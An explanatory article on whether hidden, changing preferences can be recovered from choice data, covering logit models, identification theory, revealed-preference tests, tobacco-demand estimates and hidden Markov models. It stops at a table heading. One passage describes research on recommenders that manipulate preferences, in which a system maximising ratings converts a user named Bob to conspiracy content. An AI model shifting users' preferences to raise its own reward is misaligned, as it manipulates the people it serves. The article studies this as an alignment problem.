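# When choices alone can reveal a hidden, changing preference

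## What does it mean to recover a changing preference from choices?

People's preferences change over time, and nobody can observe them directly. Economists, statisticians and the designers of recommender systems instead observe choices, such as purchases, trips and clicks. Recovering a changing preference means inferring, from a record of choices, the preferences behind them and the rule by which those preferences changed. Sometimes the record is enough to determine both, but often several quite different histories of preferences fit it equally well, and then more records of the same kind will not help.

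Ana mostly opens political news on her news app in January, and by June she mostly opens sport. Her taste may have changed, but other explanations fit the same clicks. She may have read a few match reports during a tournament and fallen into a habit. The app may have begun to offer better sports stories, so that she chooses them more often even though her tastes are the same. She may now read on a crowded train and want something light. Or she may have come to believe that the app's political coverage is unreliable, while wanting reliable political news as much as ever. If the log is short, the shift could also be chance. Someone who picks between the two subjects by tossing a coin has a 1 in 64 chance of opening three political stories followed by three sports stories, so among a million such users, about 15,600 would show this pattern.

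A little notation keeps these stories apart.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | For Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_t$ | Preference state | The hidden variable that fixes how a person values options at time $t$ | How much she likes sport relative to news |
| $M_t$ | Menu | The options actually available, called a slate when a recommender assembles it | The stories on her screen |
| $c_t$ | Context | The circumstances of the choice | Desk or train |
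| $b_t$ | Belief | What the person takes to be true of the options | Whether the politics desk is reliable |
| $y_t$ | Choice | The option taken | The story she opens |

The sequence $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ is her preference trajectory. Two rules relate the quantities in the table. The choice model, $P(y_t \mid \theta_t, M_t, c_t, b_t)$, gives the probability of each choice given her state and circumstances. The transition rule, $P(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t, y_t, M_t)$, gives the probabilities of her next preference state; the choice and the menu drop out if they don't affect later preferences. An analyst typically has the choices and a little of the context, sometimes the menus, but neither $\theta_t$ nor $b_t$. El Zarwi, Vij and Walker (2017), in *Modeling and Forecasting the Evolution of Preferences over Time*, built a model of this kind for travel, in which the hidden states are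 different preferences over modes of travel and each period's state depends on the one before.

### The logit choice model

The workhorse among choice models is the logit, which McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, developed for economics out of earlier choice theory by Luce and Marschak. Each option $j$ has a value $v_j$, and the person picks it with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{k \in M} e^{v_k}}.$$

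With two options this reduces to $P(\text{sport}) = 1/(1 + e^{-(v_S - v_N)})$, so the probability depends only on the gap between the values, $v_S - v_N$. If Ana's gap is −1 in January and +2 in June, she opens sport 27% of the time in January and 88% of the time in June. Choices reveal preferences in the sense that we can invert this formula to calculate the gap in value from an observed share of clicks.

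Suppose we multiply the values by a sensitivity $\alpha$, where a higher $\alpha$ means a more consistent chooser. A gap of 2 with $\alpha = 1$ and a gap of 1 with $\alpha = 2$ both give an 88% chance of choosing the higher-valued option. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that, in general, multiplying all values by a constant has exactly the same effect on choice probabilities as multiplying the sensitivity by it. The usual remedy is to fix the units by convention, such as setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. Comparing the strength of Ana's preference in January with its strength in June also requires assuming that her sensitivity did not change. A change in $\alpha$ alone cannot take her from 27% to 88%, because it can move a two-option probability towards or away from one half but never across it. A change in sensitivity can therefore look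 like a preference that strengthens or fades, but not one that reverses.

### Identifiable and observationally equivalent

*Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) supplied the basic definitions. A class of models contains every combination of choice model and transition rule that the analyst is willing to consider. Each member $m$ of the class implies a full probability distribution $P_m$ over the observable data. Two members $m$ and $m'$ are observationally equivalent if $P_m = P_{m'}$. If something outside the model sets the menus, this equality must hold for every menu that can occur. A quantity $g(m)$ is identifiable within the class if $g(m) = g(m')$ for every pair of observationally equivalent members.

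Koopmans illustrated equivalence with a prankster who knows the true supply and demand equations for some good. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and passes off the result as demand. All data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the fake one, so no statistical analysis can expose it. Now suppose that rainfall affects supply and is assumed not to enter demand. The fake demand equation contains rainfall, so the model rules it out. The assumption that an observed variable affects one part of a model and not another is called an exclusion restriction. This one helps only if rainfall does affect supply.

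The same construction works for Ana's log. In one model, her taste gap moves from −1 to +2. In a rival model, the gap stays at −1, but since the spring she has been reading on the train, which adds 3 to the appeal of sport, and the app does not record where she reads. Both models give her a 27% chance of choosing sport in January and an 88% chance in June.

More data would not help the analyst choose between the taste model and the train model. With twenty January clicks, the estimate of 27% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, and two thousand clicks would cut that to one point. A larger sample reduces this estimation error, but choosing between the models is an identification problem, which would remain even if the analyst knew both percentages exactly. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) distinguishes inference, which concerns how to learn from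 data, from identification, which concerns what there is to learn. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) points out that a quantity can also be identifiable but very hard to estimate.

A more complex version of this problem arises in recommender systems. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, consider models that split a user's preferences into a stable part and a part that responds to an unseen environment. They show that one can mix the two parts and undo the mixing in the step that converts preferences into item scores. The supposedly stable part then varies with the environment, but the predicted clicks stay the same, so more data cannot distinguish the two versions. Unless the analyst restricts the class of models, the split between stable and changing preferences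 is an artefact of the implementation.

Both of Ana's models predict that she will open sport 88% of the time tomorrow if nothing changes, so an app that only forecasts tomorrow's clicks can ignore the difference between them. The difference matters for predicting what she will do if she stops taking the train, because the taste model still predicts 88% while the train model predicts a return to 27%.

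Identification also comes in weaker grades than a flat yes or no:

- Point identification means that the data distribution and the assumptions leave exactly one value.
- Partial identification means that they rule out some values and leave a set, which Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, calls the identified set. If the analyst will grant that the train adds somewhere between 0 and 2 to the appeal of sport, then Ana's taste gap rose by between 1 and 3. The size of the change stays open, but its direction does not.
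- Generic identification tolerates exceptions as long as they have measure zero, so that parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would land on one with probability zero. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, argue that this is generally enough for data analysis.
- Identification up to relabelling means that everything is determined except the names or order of the hidden states. A model with $r$ hidden states always has $r!$ equivalent versions that differ only in which state carries which number. This is mostly harmless: it makes no difference whether the sport-loving state is number 1 or number 2.

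### Four things one might want to recover

"Recovering a changing preference" can mean any of four things, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. the person's present preference state;
2. the person's whole preference trajectory;
3. the transition rule;
4. the transition rule under a recommender or assistant that nobody has yet deployed.

The order is only rough, since an analyst can know a population's transition rule well and still be unsure of any one member's trajectory. The reason is that a trajectory is itself a random outcome. Suppose the model is known completely. Ana is either in a news state, where she opens sport 27% of the time, or in a sport state, where she opens it 88% of the time. She starts in the news state, moves to the sport state with probability 0.1 each week, and never moves back. Over three weeks she opens news, then sport, then sport. Multiplying out the probabilities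 of the three possible trajectories and rescaling them to sum to one gives:

| Trajectory | Probability given her choices |
|---|---|
| Switched in week 2 | 49% |
| Switched in week 3 | 14% |
| Has not switched | 37% |

So her present state is the sport state with probability 63%, and the most likely single trajectory has a probability just under one half. If she keeps opening sport for months, her present state becomes nearly certain, but the date of the switch remains uncertain. The odds of week 2 against week 3 are about 3.6 to 1, and her later choices won't change them because they depend only on what she opened in week 2. A correct model can therefore give only the correct odds for one person's past. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) treats even the ideal case, where the analyst knows the user's dynamics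 exactly, as one that yields a probability distribution over preferences.

The transition rule is a fixed feature of the model, so it makes sense to ask for a single answer, and the kind of data matters a great deal. One person's log, however long, is one draw from the distribution of possible logs. As Lewbel notes for time series in general, each new observation also adds a dimension to the joint distribution, so the analyst can hope to learn only features that stay stable over time, such as transition probabilities. For Ana, this means assuming that the rule does not change. She must also make the relevant move often enough for the analyst to estimate its probability. If she switches to sport once and never returns, her log contains one switch whether it covers a year or a decade.

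Logs from many people can get around this problem, but only with further assumptions. If the users are independent draws from one population, the analyst can learn the distribution of whole sequences of choices. Inferring a single transition rule from those sequences also requires assuming that everyone shares it. McFadden remarked that the standard way of fitting Markov transition probabilities assumes a homogeneous population, and that heterogeneity complicates the problem considerably. Suppose half of a group of news fans never change their preference, while each of the others switches permanently to sport with probability 0.2 a month. In the first month, 10% of the group is expected to switch. A pooled rule of 10% a month fits that month perfectly but predicts that 28% will still prefer news after a year, when the expected figure is 53%. Longer logs would reveal this particular mistake,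 because the group's switching rate falls as fewer people who might switch remain.

Pooling one person's choices over time assumes that their preferences stay the same. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) makes this assumption when comparing consumers' tastes. If preferences do change, its measure averages over each person's several preference states and may understate how much people differ.

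The hardest target is how preferences would change under a system that does not exist yet. Carroll and colleagues study this problem for recommenders, using slates and clicks collected under an old recommender to predict how the same users' preferences would evolve under a new one. Their method takes the choice model as known, learns from the logs how preferences respond to slates and clicks, and then simulates users forward under the new recommender. But if the old system never showed a news fan a page of nothing but sport, the logs contain no evidence of how such a page affects news fans, and two transition rules that differ only on that point are observationally equivalent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) states that we don't need to identify the whole model, but every model equivalent under the old arrangement must give the same answer about the new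 one. Carroll and colleagues hope to use logs gathered under many diverse recommenders, which would fill some of the gaps.

This last target matters to AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people want. The usual formal model of an AI system acting over time is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and one fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In this model, the human's reward function $R_\theta$ depends on a cognitive state $\theta$, and the transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ lets the AI's action $a_t$ change both that state and the rest of the world. In their example, a system can show conspiracy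 content to Bob, who at first scores it at −100 but scores it at +100 each time once he is converted. Over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. To judge whether a system influences someone, they compare the distribution of reward trajectories under the system with the distribution under a policy of doing nothing. To make that comparison for a real product, a designer would need the transition rule both with and without the system running, but the logs of a deployed product mostly cover only the first case. Their $\theta$ also includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, which is convenient for studying incentives but doesn't show whether Bob's wants have changed or only his beliefs.

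## Can choices show that a preference changed if nothing else is assumed?

Without other assumptions, choices cannot show that a preference changed, because two opposite models perfectly fit any record of Ana's choices $y_1, \dots, y_T$ from the menus $M_1, \dots, M_T$.

The free-change model allows Ana's preference to change at every step. For each $t$, let $\theta_t$ be any ranking with $y_t$ at the top. Picking her favourite from each menu then produces the choices in her log.

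The fixed-preference model treats the same story on a different day as a different option. An option is now a story $x$ together with the date $t$, the history $h_t$ of everything she has opened so far, and the context $c_t$. She has a single utility function that never changes, with $U(x, t, h_t, c_t) = 1$ if $x = y_t$ and 0 otherwise. By maximising $U$ every day, she produces the same log.

Even data from millions of users can't distinguish changing rankings from a fixed, dated utility function. Suppose every user faces the same sequence of menus, and let $P$ be any probability distribution over logs. If we draw a log from $P$ for each user, we can assign that user either the changing rankings that generate it or the fixed, dated utility function that generates it. Both methods reproduce $P$ exactly, so the two models are observationally equivalent. Kashaev and Aguiar (2022) note in *Nonparametric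 Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models* that a single time series of choices has no empirical implications once utility may differ from period to period. Neither model predicts anything about tomorrow's choices, because both leave tomorrow's ranking unspecified.

### The case for treating tastes as stable

One response is to assume stable preferences as a matter of method. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They reasoned that economists who explain a change in behaviour by a change in taste stop looking for further explanation, and that ruling this out forces them to keep searching for a change in prices or incomes.

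Their main device was "consumption capital", such as the skill in appreciating music that people build by listening to it. In this account, people want music appreciation rather than concert tickets, and they produce it from time and skill. As their skill grows, an hour of music yields more appreciation. The shadow price of appreciation, meaning the time and goods needed to produce one more unit, therefore falls, and people consume more of it even though their tastes haven't changed.

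Heroin works the other way round. Suppose a dose at first produces ten units of euphoria but only five after long use, so the price of a unit doubles. If the user cuts back from ten units to eight, heroin consumption rises from 1 dose to 1.6. If the user cuts back to four units, it falls to 0.8. Stigler and Becker conclude that use grows because demand for euphoria responds little to price, and that a tax on a harmful addictive good will therefore do little to reduce its use.

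That prediction is testable, but it follows from their assumptions about capital and demand, not from the bare claim that tastes are stable. Nobody observes a stock of music appreciation. If an analyst may let the stock depend on dates and past choices in any way that fits, every log is consistent with the model, just as with the dated utility function $U$. Stigler and Becker objected that changing tastes bring "endless degrees of freedom", but unobserved capital can bring just as many. They conceded that their thesis can't be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by how useful it is. It has much to recommend it as a research habit, but it rules out a change in Ana's taste by definition, because anything that changed can be added to the utility function as another argument.

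### What prices add

Under some fairly mild assumptions, choices can rule out a stable preference. Suppose Ana buys magazines, her utility depends only on how many of each kind she gets, more is better, and she buys the best bundle she can afford.

| | Price of sport | Price of news | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other month's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | £1 | £2 | 1 sport, 4 news | £9 | £6 |
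| June | £2 | £1 | 4 sport, 1 news | £9 | £6 |

In both January and June, she could have bought the other month's bundle and had £3 left over. Her January choice therefore implies that she strictly prefers the January bundle, and her June choice implies that she strictly prefers the June bundle. No single ranking can include both preferences, a conflict economists call a revealed-preference cycle.

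Afriat's theorem, from 1967, turns the idea into a complete test. With prices $p_t$ and quantities $q_t$, some increasing and concave utility function fits all the purchases exactly when there are numbers $v_t$ (the utility of each bundle) and $\lambda_t > 0$ (the value of an extra pound) such that, for every pair of periods,

$$v_s \le v_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (q_s - q_t).$$

For Ana this requires $v_{\text{June}} \le v_{\text{Jan}} - 3\lambda_{\text{Jan}}$ and $v_{\text{Jan}} \le v_{\text{June}} - 3\lambda_{\text{June}}$. Adding the two gives $0 \le -3(\lambda_{\text{Jan}} + \lambda_{\text{June}})$, which is impossible.

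So these choices rule out a stable preference of this kind, but several other explanations fit them. A stronger taste for sport acts like a discount on sport magazines. If each sport magazine became worth over £1 more to her by June, its effective price would drop below £1, the January bundle would effectively cost more than the June one, and the cycle would disappear. It would also disappear if each news magazine had lost more than £1 of its value to her. January may instead have been the unusual month, or she may have made a mistake.

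We can infer even less when choices pass the test. Suppose Ana's budget had tripled by June and she bought 12 sport magazines and 3 news magazines. That bundle would have cost £18 in January, when she had £9, so her purchases could not have formed a cycle however much her tastes had changed.

### The least taste change that explains tobacco purchases

*Prices versus preferences* (Adams, Blundell and colleagues, 2015) builds on Afriat's inequalities to study smoking in Britain. It writes utility as $v(q) + \alpha_t q^1$, where $v$ never changes, $q^1$ is the quantity of tobacco and $\alpha_t$ shifts the taste for it. The paper proves that even though taste can change for only one good, some sequence of $\alpha_t$ fits any data in which the quantity of that good differs in every period. The proof uses the effective prices from Ana's example. If tobacco's effective price is high enough in every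 period, the bundle with more tobacco always ranks higher, and a ranking by quantity can't contain a cycle.

They therefore asked how little taste change would do, and looked for the $\alpha_t$ with the smallest sum of squares that satisfies the inequalities. Their data came from the UK Family Expenditure Survey for every second year from 1980 to 2000, and covered people aged 25 to 35 in 1980. They split them by whether they had stayed in school past 15, and followed three points in the distribution of tobacco spending, labelled light, moderate and heavy smokers. The estimated shares of non-durable spending that went on tobacco were:

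| | Left school by 15: 1980 | 2000 | Stayed on: 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods over these years, but the price rise alone could not explain the purchases of any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, explaining the purchases of the more educated required a significantly larger shift in preferences away from tobacco. Among heavy smokers, the difference between education groups was not significant, and the shift required for the less educated was indistinguishable from zero in several years. When Adams and colleagues also separated light from heavy drinkers, the education gap remained significant only for moderate smokers who drank little.

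The survey drew new households each year, so all this depends on assuming that neither prices nor changing tastes altered the order of smokers within an education group. The estimates are also lower bounds, because far larger taste changes fit the same purchases and the method picks the smallest by convention. Adams and colleagues used two-year gaps partly to weaken the effect of habit, and their measure of taste would include anything smokers had learned about heart disease.

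### When everyone's tastes may change

Researchers can use data on many people who face different sequences of menus to test a weaker assumption than a stable preference. In Kashaev and Aguiar's dynamic random utility model, each person's utility can change in every period, with any pattern of correlation over time. The model's only substantial restriction is an exclusion restriction, which requires that the distribution of utilities in the population not depend on which menus people faced.

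To see how that can fail, suppose an experimenter gives everyone in a large group £9 in each of two months. A random half face Ana's January prices and then her June prices, and the rest face them in reverse order. Consider someone who, like Ana, would form a cycle in the original order. The bundle this person would pick in the first month would cost less than £9 at the other prices. Utility is fixed within a month, so at those other prices the same person would pick something they liked better, which they could not have afforded at the original prices. The same reasoning applies to the second month. Everyone who would form a cycle in the original order would therefore, in the reverse order, choose a bundle in each month that they could not afford at the other month's prices. If 30% of the first half form cycles but only 20% of the other half make that pair of choices, then, sampling error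 aside, changing tastes can't explain the data unless the tastes respond to the prices themselves.

Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, extended the theory and tested it on an online experiment with 2,135 people. The experiment used three lotteries, one paying 0 or 50 tokens with equal chances, another paying 10 or 30, and a third that was an even mixture of the two. Each person chose once from each of the three possible pairs, in random order. About 92% made choices consistent with a fixed ranking. This is weak evidence of stability, because someone who tossed a coin for each choice would do so 75% of the time, and Kashaev and colleagues describe the individual test as having low power. Across the whole sample, they could not reject the dynamic random utility model ($p = 0.72$). They did reject a version in which every ranking obeys expected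 utility theory ($p < 0.001$), which requires the mixed lottery to rank between the other two and so allows only two of the six strict rankings.

A sample can thus fit a model of changing tastes even though the choices of 8% of its members contradict a model of fixed tastes. This doesn't show that those people's tastes changed. Kashaev and colleagues suggest that people may instead have made mistakes in valuing the lotteries, perhaps through fatigue, and in this model a mistake looks the same as a brief change of taste.

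### The same frequencies from different preferences

Suppose the model is right, and the analyst knows exactly how often the population chooses each option from every possible menu. This still may not determine how common each preference is. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Fishburn (1998) with demonstrating the problem, and four options are enough to produce it. Let them be football (F), tennis (T), politics (P) and economics (E), and consider two populations, each split evenly between two rankings:

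| Population | Half rank | Half rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | F > T > P > E | T > F > E > P |
| B | F > T > E > P | T > F > P > E |

In both populations, when football and tennis are both on the menu, half the people choose each. When only one sport is on the menu, everyone chooses it. When the choice is between politics and economics, half choose each. Every menu therefore produces the same choice frequencies in A and B, even though football fans prefer politics to economics in A and economics to politics in B.

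The ambiguity also applies to transition rules. Suppose everyone draws a new ranking each month from the four in the table, with equal chances. Or suppose half the people always redraw from A's two rankings and the other half always redraw from B's. Since A and B produce the same choices from every menu, any given sequence of choices has the same probability under both arrangements, even if the analyst follows each person for years. Yet people can move between A's rankings and B's only under the first arrangement.

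With three options or fewer and every menu observed, only one distribution of preferences can fit the choice frequencies, as Kashaev and colleagues note. For larger sets, Turansick (2022) identified exactly which choice frequencies fit only one distribution. Restricting the preferences can also make the distribution unique. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) proved that this happens when people choose among lotteries and every preference obeys expected utility. But expected utility failed in the lottery experiment, and *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that the distribution may not be unique under some well-known weaker theories.

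### Taste or noise

A related problem is that, in the logit model, a larger gap in value has the same effect on choices as greater sensitivity to that gap. If Ana's probability of choosing sport over news rises from 0.73 to 0.88, the gap in value may have doubled from 1 to 2, or the noise in her choices may have halved, perhaps because she now reads the headlines more carefully.

A third option can help distinguish a change in taste from a change in noise. Suppose Ana values sport at 1, news at 0 and weather at −1, so that she also picks news over weather 73% of the time. That figure rises to 88% as well if her noise halves, but stays at 73% if only her taste for sport has grown. The comparison works because we assume that her taste changed for sport alone. If all the gaps between her values had doubled, the probabilities would be the same as with half the noise.

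### Separating wants from the way people pursue them

Noise is only one feature of how a person turns wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered all such features at once in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers a person's reward function $R$ from behaviour. They describe a person by $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees at most the policy $\pi = p(R)$.

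Their basic theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$ will do. Suppose $\pi$ is Ana's complete pattern of clicks. Three very simple accounts of her fit it:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these clicks regardless.
- She wants exactly to make these clicks, and her planner picks whatever gives the most immediate reward.
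- She wants to avoid exactly these clicks, and her planner picks whatever gives the least.

If a person's choices reverse between January and June, their preference may have reversed while their planner stayed fixed, or their preference may have stayed fixed while their planner switched from picking the best option to picking the worst. Both explanations give the same behaviour. A change in logit noise alone could never make a fixed preference appear to reverse.

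Armstrong and Mindermann argue that trying to rule out these silly-looking accounts by favouring the simplest explanation makes things worse. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy, so no account can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three silly accounts is the policy plus a few lines of code, so its length is close to the minimum. A sensible account, with Ana's real wants and real biases, is longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward in that account adds almost nothing to its length, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its opposite. A wrong guess can have serious consequences. Whatever an AI system does on her behalf, its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

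One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and the sensible account would be the shortest in a suitably chosen language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and offer their claim about simplicity as a semi-formal argument about reasonable languages, though nobody has precisely defined "reasonable". The objection weakens their result but doesn't help the analyst much, because the analyst would have to know which account was sensible to choose the language.

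A more practical reply is that nobody infers preferences without assuming something about how people choose. If people follow a logit rule with a known noise level, their behaviour determines the reward function closely enough to rank every policy correctly. But people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. If we fit a logit model to someone who procrastinates every evening, we will conclude that they enjoy procrastinating.

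People also seem to understand what others want well enough, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, and they propose building such assumptions into the inference. This seems right, and it makes their result less bleak than it first appears, because the assumptions needed may be quite ordinary, even though they aren't in the data.

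Researchers can also try to learn the planner separately, from tasks where they already know what the person wants. Suppose Ana had done the same paid puzzles in January and June and made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate. That would be evidence against a change in her planner, and so for a change in her taste, provided she chooses what to read in much the same way as she solves puzzles.

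## When can a hidden Markov model recover preference states and their transitions?

A model that allows a new preference every day can explain any log of choices. A hidden Markov model is more restrictive. It assumes that Ana's preference state $\theta_t$ is always one of $K$ states, each with its own choice distribution. Whenever she is in state $i$, she picks option $y$ with probability $\mu_i(y)$. Her next state depends only on her present one, through a transition matrix $Q$ whose entry $Q_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Neither $Q$ nor the choice distributions change over time.

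The probability of a log is then a sum over all the trajectories that could have produced it:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\sum_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T}\pi_{\theta_1}\,\mu_{\theta_1}(y_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}Q_{\theta_{t-1}\theta_t}\,\mu_{\theta_t}(y_t).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that she starts in state $i$. Analysts often assume that the process is stationary, so $\pi_i$ is also the long-run share of time she spends in state $i$. The formula implies that once we know her state, her past clicks don't help predict the next one.

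### A two-state example

Suppose Ana chooses between sport and news every week. In state A she opens sport with probability 0.9, and in state B with probability 0.3. In logit terms, her taste gap is about +2.2 in A and −0.8 in B. Each week she stays in her present state with probability 0.9. The analyst knows that there are two states and exactly how often each sequence of clicks occurs, but doesn't know any of the numbers above.

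Score a sport click as 1 and a news click as 0. She spends half her time in each state, so the mean is $m = 0.6$. The covariance between clicks $k$ weeks apart, called the autocovariance at lag $k$, is

$$C_k = 0.09 \times 0.8^k.$$

The 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the distance from each state's sport probability to the mean. The 0.8 is $\lambda = Q_{AA} + Q_{BB} - 1$, which measures how persistent the states are. So $C_1 = 0.072$ and $C_2 = 0.0576$. The analyst can divide $C_2$ by $C_1$ to get $\lambda = 0.8$, and then divide $C_1$ by $\lambda$ to get 0.09.

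This is not yet enough, because a rival model has the same mean and the same autocovariances at every lag:

| | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sport in A | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Chance of sport in B | 0.3 | 0 |
| Chance of staying in A | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Chance of staying in B | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Share of weeks in A | 50% | 80% |
| Sport in any given week | 60% | 60% |
| Sport three weeks running | 33.7% | 31.1% |

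The two models agree about every pair of weeks, however far apart, and differ only about three or more weeks together. The analyst therefore needs a third moment, $T = E[(y_1-m)(y_2-m)(y_3-m)]$. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the amounts by which the chance of sport in each state differs from the mean. In any two-state model,

$$d_A d_B = -\frac{C_1^2}{C_2}, \qquad d_A + d_B = \frac{T}{C_2}.$$

In Ana's case $T = 0$, so the two deviations are equal and opposite. Their product is −0.09, so they must be +0.3 and −0.3, which gives sport probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The mean is halfway between these, so she spends equal time in each state and the two staying probabilities are equal. They add up to 1.8, so each is 0.9. In the rival model $T$ is −0.026, which gives different probabilities.

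Now suppose that Ana stays in her state with probability 0.5, so that her state each week is a fresh coin toss. Then $\lambda = 0$, every autocovariance is zero, and each click is sport with probability 0.6 regardless of her past clicks. States with sport probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 produce the same distribution of clicks as states with 0.8 and 0.4, or as a single state with 0.6, so the analyst can't tell these possibilities apart, however many clicks there are. If $\lambda$ is only slightly above zero, the model can still be recovered, but the analyst must calculate it from the ratio of two tiny covariances, so small sampling errors can change the result a great deal.

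### Why three choices are enough

The argument for more than two states turns on the middle week. Once we know Ana's state in week 2, her clicks in weeks 1, 2 and 3 are independent of one another. So the probability of any three clicks is

$$P(y_1,y_2,y_3)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i\,a_i(y_1)\,\mu_i(y_2)\,c_i(y_3),$$

where $a_i$ and $c_i$ are the distributions of her clicks in the week before and the week after she is in state $i$. The second of these is $c_i(y) = \sum_j Q_{ij}\,\mu_j(y)$.

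These probabilities form a three-way table, with one dimension for each week, and the formula splits it into $K$ simple tables, one for each state. To see why only one split is possible in Ana's case, compare how often each pattern of clicks in weeks 1 and 3 occurs overall with how often it occurs together with a sport click in week 2:

| Weeks 1 and 3 | Overall | With sport in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
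| Sport, sport | 0.4176 | 0.3370 |
| Sport, news | 0.1824 | 0.0950 |
| News, sport | 0.1824 | 0.0950 |
| News, news | 0.2176 | 0.0730 |

When Ana is in state A in week 2, she opens sport that week 90% of the time. If we subtract 0.9 times the "overall" column from the last column, state A's contribution therefore cancels and only state B's remains. Within a single state, weeks 1 and 3 are independent, so if we arrange the four remaining numbers in a square, its rows are proportional. Subtracting 0.3 times the column removes state B in the same way. For a general multiplier $z$, the rows are proportional only if

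$$z^2 - 1.2z + 0.27 = 0,$$

and the only solutions are 0.9 and 0.3. An analyst with data on just two weeks would have only one table and nothing to subtract it from.

Allman and colleagues based their analysis of hidden Markov models on J. Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables, which generalizes this fact. Kruskal also pointed out that a two-way table with two or more hidden classes never has a unique split.

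Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, turned this approach into a theorem with explicit conditions. In a settled process that visits every state, the distribution of three consecutive choices determines $Q$ and every $\mu_i$, up to relabelling, if:

- the analyst knows the number of states $K$;
- the choice distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights;
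- the transition matrix has full rank, meaning that none of its rows is a weighted sum of the others.

The last two conditions make each of the three sets of distributions, $a_i$, $\mu_i$ and $c_i$, linearly independent, so the split is unique. The middle set gives the choice distributions directly. Because these are linearly independent, only one set of weights can combine them into $c_i$, and those weights are row $i$ of $Q$. De Castro, Gassiat and Lacour (2015), in *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models*, note that a model of this general kind needs at least three consecutive observations.

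The theorem doesn't require a logit or any other formula for the choice distributions. It requires the process to keep returning to every state, so it doesn't cover a single log in which Ana switches to sport for good. But if many users share her transition rule, the analyst can apply the same argument to their early choices, when some users are still in each state.

### Where recovery fails

The full-rank condition fails when two states have the same transition probabilities. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister, 2014) gives a general counterexample. For a simple case, suppose Ana has a news state, a football state and a tennis state. She is equally likely to return to news from either sport state, and a fresh coin toss each sports week decides which sport state she is in. In one model, she always opens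 football in the football state and tennis in the tennis state. In another, she opens the favoured sport 75% of the time and the other sport 25% of the time. In both models, she is equally likely to open football or tennis each sports week, independently of other weeks, so her clicks cannot distinguish the models. A third model, with a single sport state and no favourite between football and tennis, also fits, so the analyst can't determine the number of states either.

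Linear independence fails more often in practice. Suppose Ana has three states, in which she opens sport with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The middle distribution is the average of the other two, so the three are not linearly independent. The three-state model has nine unknown numbers: six in the transition matrix and three sport probabilities. Runs of three clicks give only four separate facts: how often she opens sport in one week, in two consecutive weeks, in both weeks 1 and 3, and in all three weeks. Runs of four give eight facts, and runs of five give sixteen.

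Such counts can rule recovery out but can't guarantee it. Allman and colleagues cite a three-class model of four yes-or-no variables in which 14 unknowns face 15 facts, yet infinitely many sets of values fit. But they also proved that in a settled hidden Markov model with $K$ states and $J$ options, $2k+1$ consecutive choices are generically enough when

$$\binom{k+J-1}{J-1} \ge K.$$

With two options and $K$ states, this means $2K-1$ choices, or five for Ana's three states. Petrie had proved generic identifiability nearly forty years earlier, but he assumed that the analyst knows the distribution of the whole infinite sequence of choices.

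Alexandrovich and colleagues replaced linear independence with the much weaker condition that no two states have the same choice distribution. Their theorem still requires a full-rank transition matrix and a process that keeps moving among all its states. If the process has settled into its long-run distribution, the joint distribution of $2K+1$ consecutive choices determines the model. If it may start in any state with any probability, their proof uses $(2K+1)(K^2-2K+2)+1$ consecutive choices. Only the true model has to meet these conditions, so the theorem also rules out rival models with the same number of states that violate them.

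The table gives the number of consecutive choices that each theorem requires:

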